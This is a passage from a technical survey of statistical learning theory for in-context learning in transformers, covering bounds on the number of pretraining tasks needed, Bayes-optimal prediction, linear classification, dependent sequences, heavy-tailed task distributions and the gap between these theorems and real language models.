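In 2023, Yingcong Li and co-authors bounded the error of in-context learning using the stability of the algorithm that the transformer implements. Suppose that replacing one of $i$ examples in the prompt changes the loss on the next prediction by at most $K/i$, as one would expect of a model that averages over its input. Replacing one training example then changes the total loss of its sequence by at most $1+K(1+\ln n)$, so the gap between training loss and risk is of order $(1+K\ln n)/\sqrt{nT}$. For a fixed model with $K=1$, $n=100$, $T=1{,}000$ and $\delta=0.05$, this bounds the gap by 0.027, compared with 0.043 when each sequence is treated as a single score. The approach also covers trajectories of stable systems, where the effect of a changed state dies out. However, Azizian and Hasan (2026) point out in *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context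 Learning?* that the set of tasks is finite and the same in training and use. In the terms of Section 1, this is a multi-task guarantee.

Jingfeng Wu and co-authors asked in the same year how many training tasks linear regression needs. They studied a very simple transformer, with one layer and linear attention, whose prediction for an input $x$ is

$$\hat y=\Big(\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m y_ix_i\Big)^{\!\top}Wx.$$

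Only the matrix $W$ is trained. If the inputs are uncorrelated and the task vectors have no preferred direction, the best $W$ is a multiple $c$ of the identity, so pretraining only determines how much to shrink the average. With 10 input dimensions, 50 examples, noise of variance 1 and task vectors of length 1, the best $c$ is 0.70, which lowers the excess risk from 0.42 without shrinkage to 0.30. Wu and co-authors proved that a small number of independent tasks is enough to train such a model well for a fixed prompt length. The fixed length matters because the model with $c=0.70$ has an excess risk of 1.13 on prompts of 10 examples, worse than always predicting zero.

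### Two parts of the error

In *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, Wakayama and Suzuki (2026) consider tasks from several families, such as linear functions and combinations of fixed curves. A draw from $Q$ selects a family and then a function $f$ from it. The inputs are i.i.d., and each label is $f(x)$ plus independent noise, so within-task independence holds.

Under the squared loss, the best possible prediction is the posterior mean, the average of $f(x)$ over all functions, weighted by their probability given the prompt. The risk of any model is the sum of two parts:

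- The Bayes gap is the average squared difference between the model's prediction and the posterior mean.
- The posterior variance is the uncertainty about $f(x)$ that remains given the prompt.

The cross term vanishes because, for any given prompt, $f(x)$ deviates from its posterior mean by zero on average. For example, suppose a task is an unknown mean drawn from a standard normal distribution, and observation noise has variance 1. After four observations, the posterior variance is 0.20. A model that predicts the plain average of the observations has a risk of 0.25, so its Bayes gap is 0.05. More pretraining can remove this gap, but reducing the posterior variance requires more observations.

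### Fast rates in the number of tasks

Wakayama and Suzuki bound the Bayes gap for a transformer with uniform attention, which encodes each example as $J$ features, averages them over the prompt and combines the average with the new input. If the posterior mean changes smoothly with the prompt, with a smoothness exponent $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, the expected gap is, up to logarithms, at most of order

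$$J^{-2\alpha/(d+1)}+\frac{J}{nT}+\frac1T.$$

The first term is the error of approximating the posterior mean with $J$ features. With the best $J$, the first two terms together are of order $(nT)^{-2\alpha/(d+1+2\alpha)}$. For $\alpha=1$ and a million training examples, this rate is 0.001 with one input dimension and 0.12 with ten. The prompt length does not affect the exponent, because averaging reduces a prompt of any length to $J$ numbers.

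The $1/T$ term is much smaller than the $1/\sqrt T$ term that is unavoidable in general (Section 3). In the example with two random signs, the learner had to choose one sign, whereas a model that can approximate the posterior mean can average over both. An error of order $1/\sqrt T$ in the weights of that average shifts the model's predictions by about as much, which adds a term of order $1/T$ to the expected squared loss.

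In Wakayama and Suzuki's experiments with an ordinary transformer, the Bayes gap shrank as either $n$ or $T$ grew. A formula with terms in $nT$ and $T$ explained 91% of the variation in the gap, while a formula with only $T$ explained 3% and one with only $n$ explained 2%. The combined formula has one more free constant, but that can hardly account for the difference.

Li and Yang (2026), in *Learning to Infer*, obtain the same kind of rate for statistical estimation. They simulate $T$ data sets of $n$ i.i.d. observations with known parameters and train a network to recover the parameters. Instead of attention, the network alternates between averaging over the observations and correcting its current estimate. Their benchmark is the maximum likelihood estimate, which chooses the parameters that make the data most probable. On a new simulated data set, the expected squared distance between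 the two estimates is, up to constants and the error left by imperfect training, at most

$$\frac{p\,\big[(\ln n)^2+\ln T\big]}{T}+\varepsilon_{\text{net}}^2+\frac1{n^2},$$

where $p$ is the number of network weights and $\varepsilon_{\text{net}}$ is the accuracy with which such a network can approximate the classical estimate. The last term appears because training aims at the posterior mean, which differs from the maximum likelihood estimate by about $1/n$.

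The maximum likelihood estimate has a squared error of order $1/n$, so the network matches it for large $n$ if all three terms are much smaller than $1/n$. For one parameter, one-dimensional observations and the least smoothness that the theorem allows, $n^{1.5}(\ln n)^5$ tasks are enough, or about two million for $n=100$. Under stronger smoothness conditions, the number of tasks required is nearly linear in $n$. Both independence assumptions hold exactly here because a computer generates the tasks, and two million simulations may take little compute. But the guarantee is for the average error over data sets from the simulator, and real data may come from a different distribution. In small samples, the trained network had a lower squared error than maximum likelihood in logistic regression, which is possible because training directly minimises the average error for that sample size.

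### Errors that more pretraining cannot remove

In a mixture of families, the posterior variance also includes uncertainty about the family. Wakayama and Suzuki show that this part shrinks exponentially with the number of examples $m$ in the prompt. The posterior variance is at most the minimax risk of the true family plus terms that fall like $e^{-cm}$. Suppose the true family has a prior probability of 10% and only one rival, and each example raises its natural log odds by 0.5 on average. After ten examples, the odds against it fall from 9 to about 0.06. The minimax risk falls much more slowly, for example like $k/m$ in linear regression with $k$ known features.

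Seo and Kim (2026), in *Nonparametric In-Context Learning under Growing Geometric Complexity*, prove that no number of independent pretraining tasks can remove this remaining error in the worst case. Their inputs lie near several curved surfaces, and the task is to predict a smooth function on them. For one surface of dimension $r$ and functions of smoothness $\alpha$, every method has a squared error of order at least

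$$m^{-2\alpha/(2\alpha+r)}$$

for some distribution over tasks. With $r=2$, $\alpha=1$ and 100 examples, this is 0.1 without constants. With ten equally likely surfaces, only about ten examples come from the surface that matters, and the value rises to 0.32.

In the proof, the surface is divided into small cells, and the function has a small bump in each cell that points up or down at random. With unlimited pretraining, a learner can know exactly how the functions are generated, but the directions of the bumps are new in every task, and examples in one cell carry no information about the others. The lower bound holds only for the worst meta-distribution. As Seo and Kim note, if every task is the zero function, a model that always predicts zero makes no error. They also show that a transformer can reach the lower bound up to a constant if the number of tasks is polynomial in the prompt length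 and the transformer fits the training data almost perfectly. They do not prove that gradient descent finds such a fit.

Prompts can also be uninformative in a way that has nothing to do with sample size. Mguni, Ma and Wang (2026), in *On the Limits of Prompt-Conditioned Language Models as General-Purpose Solvers*, treat the prompt as a channel that carries information about the task. Suppose there are $N$ equally likely tasks, and any single response to two of them has an average loss of at least $s$. If the model's internal version of the prompt carries at most $B$ units of information about the task, the average loss is at least

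$$s\left(1-\frac{B+\ln2}{\ln N}\right).$$

With 1,000 tasks and $B=3$, the information needed to distinguish about 20 tasks, the bound is $0.47s$, however much data the model was trained on. The paper's example is a patient who reports pain on a ten-point scale when the right treatment depends on the exact severity. Extra examples in the prompt help only if they increase $B$, so the result limits a given channel, not in-context learning in general.

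Mguni and colleagues prove a similar limit for safety rules that restrict the model's outputs. If the correct probability of an emergency is 0.9 and a rule caps the stated probability at 0.5, the loss is at least 0.37 even if the model has identified the task perfectly. This minimum is the KL divergence between the two forecasts.

### Linear classification

*Transformers are almost optimal metalearners for linear classification* (Magen and Vardi, 2025) studies the one-matrix model of Wu and co-authors for classification. Each task has a vector $\mu$ of length $R$ in an unknown $k$-dimensional subspace that all tasks share. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and the input is $y\mu$ plus standard Gaussian noise in all $d$ dimensions.

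A suitable $W$ can reduce the number of examples the prompt needs. The average of $y_ix_i$ over the prompt is $\mu$ plus noise of variance $1/m$ in each coordinate. With $W=I$, the inner product of this average with $yx$ has mean $R^2$, and the two noise vectors add a random term of size $\sqrt{d/m}$, so the signal exceeds this noise only if $m$ is well above $d/R^4$. If $W$ projects onto the shared subspace, the random term shrinks to $\sqrt{k/m}$, and $k/R^4$ examples are enough. For $d=10{,}000$, $k=30$, $R=4$ and ten examples, the error rate is about 31% without the projection and about 0.02% with it.

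Magen and Vardi prove that gradient descent on a classification loss finds a matrix that works almost as well as the projection. When the training data are separable, the loss has no finite minimiser, but the direction of $W$ converges to the solution with the largest margin, and they analyse that solution. Up to logarithmic factors, the theorem requires about $dk/R^2$ training tasks with $d/R^2$ examples each, or 18,750 tasks with 625 examples in the example above. A new task then needs about $k/R^4$ examples for a small constant error. Even a learner that knows the subspace needs about that many, while one that sees only the new task needs about $d/R^4$.

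The signal in the new task may be stronger or weaker than in training. In simulations with $d=500$, $k=30$ and 20,000 tasks, the trained model performed nearly as well as a classifier given the subspace. The guarantee is much weaker at this scale, because the exponent in the error bound is divided by $\ln^2(T/\delta)$, which is 166 for 20,000 tasks and $\delta=0.05$. The theorem also assumes the Gaussian model and i.i.d. examples and tasks. Aliakbarpour and colleagues' result for halfspaces in Section 7 holds for any distribution of inputs, but does not come with an efficient algorithm.

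### Sequences with long memory

Azizian and Hasan drop the assumption that data within a task are independent. Each task has a parameter vector $\theta$, and the distribution of the next value may depend on $\theta$ and the entire past, not just on the current state as in a Markovian sequence. They still assume that the tasks are i.i.d.

They measure dependence with the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance by which one must move probability mass to turn one distribution into another. Their weak-dependence condition concerns two pasts that agree except in their last value, at step $s$. For every later step $i$, the distributions of $x_i$ given these two pasts must satisfy

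$$W_1\big(\Pr(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_s,\theta),\ \Pr(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{s-1},x_s',\theta)\big)\le B\,(1+\|\theta\|).$$

Suppose each value is 0.9 times the previous one plus fresh noise. Raising one value by 1 raises the expected value ten steps later by 0.35, and the Wasserstein distance is also 0.35. In a random walk, the distance stays at 1 forever. The condition can still hold with a larger $B$, whereas the mixing conditions of Section 9 require the effect to fade. But the limit must cover every possible change to $x_s$, so this simple form of the condition requires the changes to be bounded.

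A second constant $A$ limits how far the distribution of each value moves when $\theta$ changes, and a third, $L$, limits how much the model's predictions change, averaged over the sequence, when one value changes. Up to logarithms and factors for the size of the model class, the transfer risk exceeds the training loss by at most

$$c_\delta\,\frac{L\sqrt n\,\big(1+A\sqrt n+Bn\big)}{\sqrt T},$$

where $c_\delta$ depends on the failure probability. If $A$, $B$ and $L$ are all about 1, $T$ must be well above $n^3$, which is about 33,000 for sequences of 32 values. Longer sequences make the bound worse, although they contain more data.

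The bound grows with $n$ partly because it allows unbounded values and partly because of $L$, so the growth does not mean that longer sequences harm the model. With a bounded loss, the bound for a fixed model is of order $1/\sqrt T$ whatever the dependence. If changing one of $i$ earlier values changes the next prediction by only $K/i$ times as much, as in the stability argument above, $L$ is about $K\ln n/n$ and the bound falls to order $K\ln n\,(A+B\sqrt n)/\sqrt T$. For independent examples, $B=0$ and the bound grows only as $\ln n$.

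Azizian and Hasan tested the effect of memory on simulated processes in which the influence of past values decays slowly. With strong memory and prompts of 32 values, the squared error tripled when they reduced the number of training tasks from 5,000 to 500. With weak memory, it hardly changed. These results agree with the theorem on the direction of the effect, but the theorem overestimates the number of tasks needed.

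### Heavy-tailed task distributions

A distribution has heavy tails if extreme values are much more common than under a normal distribution. Azizian and Hasan describe the tail by an exponent $q\ge2$ for which the average of $\|\theta\|^q$ over tasks is finite. The tail is heavier when the largest such $q$ is smaller. For Student's t-distribution with 3, 5 and 10 degrees of freedom, the largest whole-number $q$ is 2, 4 and 9, respectively.

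The exponent does not change the $1/\sqrt T$ rate, because the variance of $\theta$ is finite in every case. It changes how the bound depends on $\delta$:

$$c_\delta=\begin{cases}(\ln(1/\delta))^{3/2}&\text{if }\delta\ge Te^{-q},\\[2pt]\delta^{-1/q}&\text{if }\delta<Te^{-q}.\end{cases}$$

For $q=4$, the second case applies to every $\delta$ once there are more than 55 tasks. With $\delta=0.001$, the factor is 32 for $q=2$, 5.6 for $q=4$ and 2.2 for $q=9$. Since the bound falls like $1/\sqrt T$, matching the $q=9$ bound with $q=2$ takes about 215 times as many tasks, ignoring the other factors that depend on $q$.

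Heavy tails also have an advantage. Azizian and Hasan's second theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian predictor and a new task $\theta^*$. After $m$ examples, the average divergence between the tasks that the predictor still considers plausible and the true one is, apart from a term of order $\ln m/m$, proportional to

$$\frac1m\ln\frac1{\pi(\theta^*)},$$

where $\pi$ is the density of the training tasks. Suppose $\theta$ is a single number with mean 0 and variance 1. For a task at $\theta^*=6$, the logarithm is 18.9 if $\pi$ is normal and 7.7 if it is a t-distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, so the heavy-tailed model needs about 40% as many examples. At $\theta^*=1$, the normal distribution is slightly better, at 1.4 against 1.8.

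In experiments on linear regression with unlimited training tasks, transformers trained on light-tailed distributions did best on tasks near the centre, while those trained on heavy-tailed distributions did best on tasks far from it. With few training tasks, the heavy-tailed models lost their advantage.

### How far this is from language models

Language models motivate most of this work, but the theorems describe much simpler models. Magen and Vardi train a single matrix. Wakayama and Suzuki, and Li and Yang, study networks that replace attention with plain averages. An average ignores the order of the examples, which is harmless only if they are exchangeable. Seo and Kim's transformer has standard attention, but their theorem assumes that training finds a nearly optimal fit. The experiments in these papers use synthetic tasks, though Li and Yang also analyse real data.

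The assumption that a trained transformer behaves like the ideal Bayesian predictor is also doubtful when the prompt is short and ambiguous, as few-shot prompts often are. Gagnon, Elmoznino and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Token Prediction Should be Ambiguity-Sensitive*, trained transformers of four sizes on sequences from about 12,000 related hidden Markov models, in which an unseen state determines the probabilities of the visible symbols. The exact Bayesian prediction could be computed, and the transformers came close to it late in the sequence. Early on, when many of the hidden Markov models were still plausible, transformers of every size fell clearly short of it.

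Language data fit the meta-distribution picture only loosely. Gagnon and colleagues describe the usual analogy, in which hidden factors such as a document's topic play the role of the task, but note that real text goes far beyond it. Nobody labels the tasks, and one document may contain several, such as an argument, a table and a translated quotation, so it is unclear what $T$ counts. Documents are also not independent draws, because people copy, quote and answer one another. If a million documents consist of groups of 100 near-copies, they count as about 10,000 independent ones, and a $1/\sqrt T$ term is ten times larger than it would be for a million independent documents. None of the theorems in this section covers dependence between training sequences.

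Prompts also differ from the documents used in training. Wakayama and Suzuki show that if only the distribution of the inputs changes, the Bayes gap changes by at most a constant times the Wasserstein distance between the old and new prompt distributions. Their result does not cover new kinds of task.

Jeon and Van Roy extend the analysis of an ideal learner in Section 8 to sequences that a transformer generates and to mixtures of such sources, which brings it closer to language in one respect. Their results describe how much information the data contain, and a real network with limited computing power may extract less.
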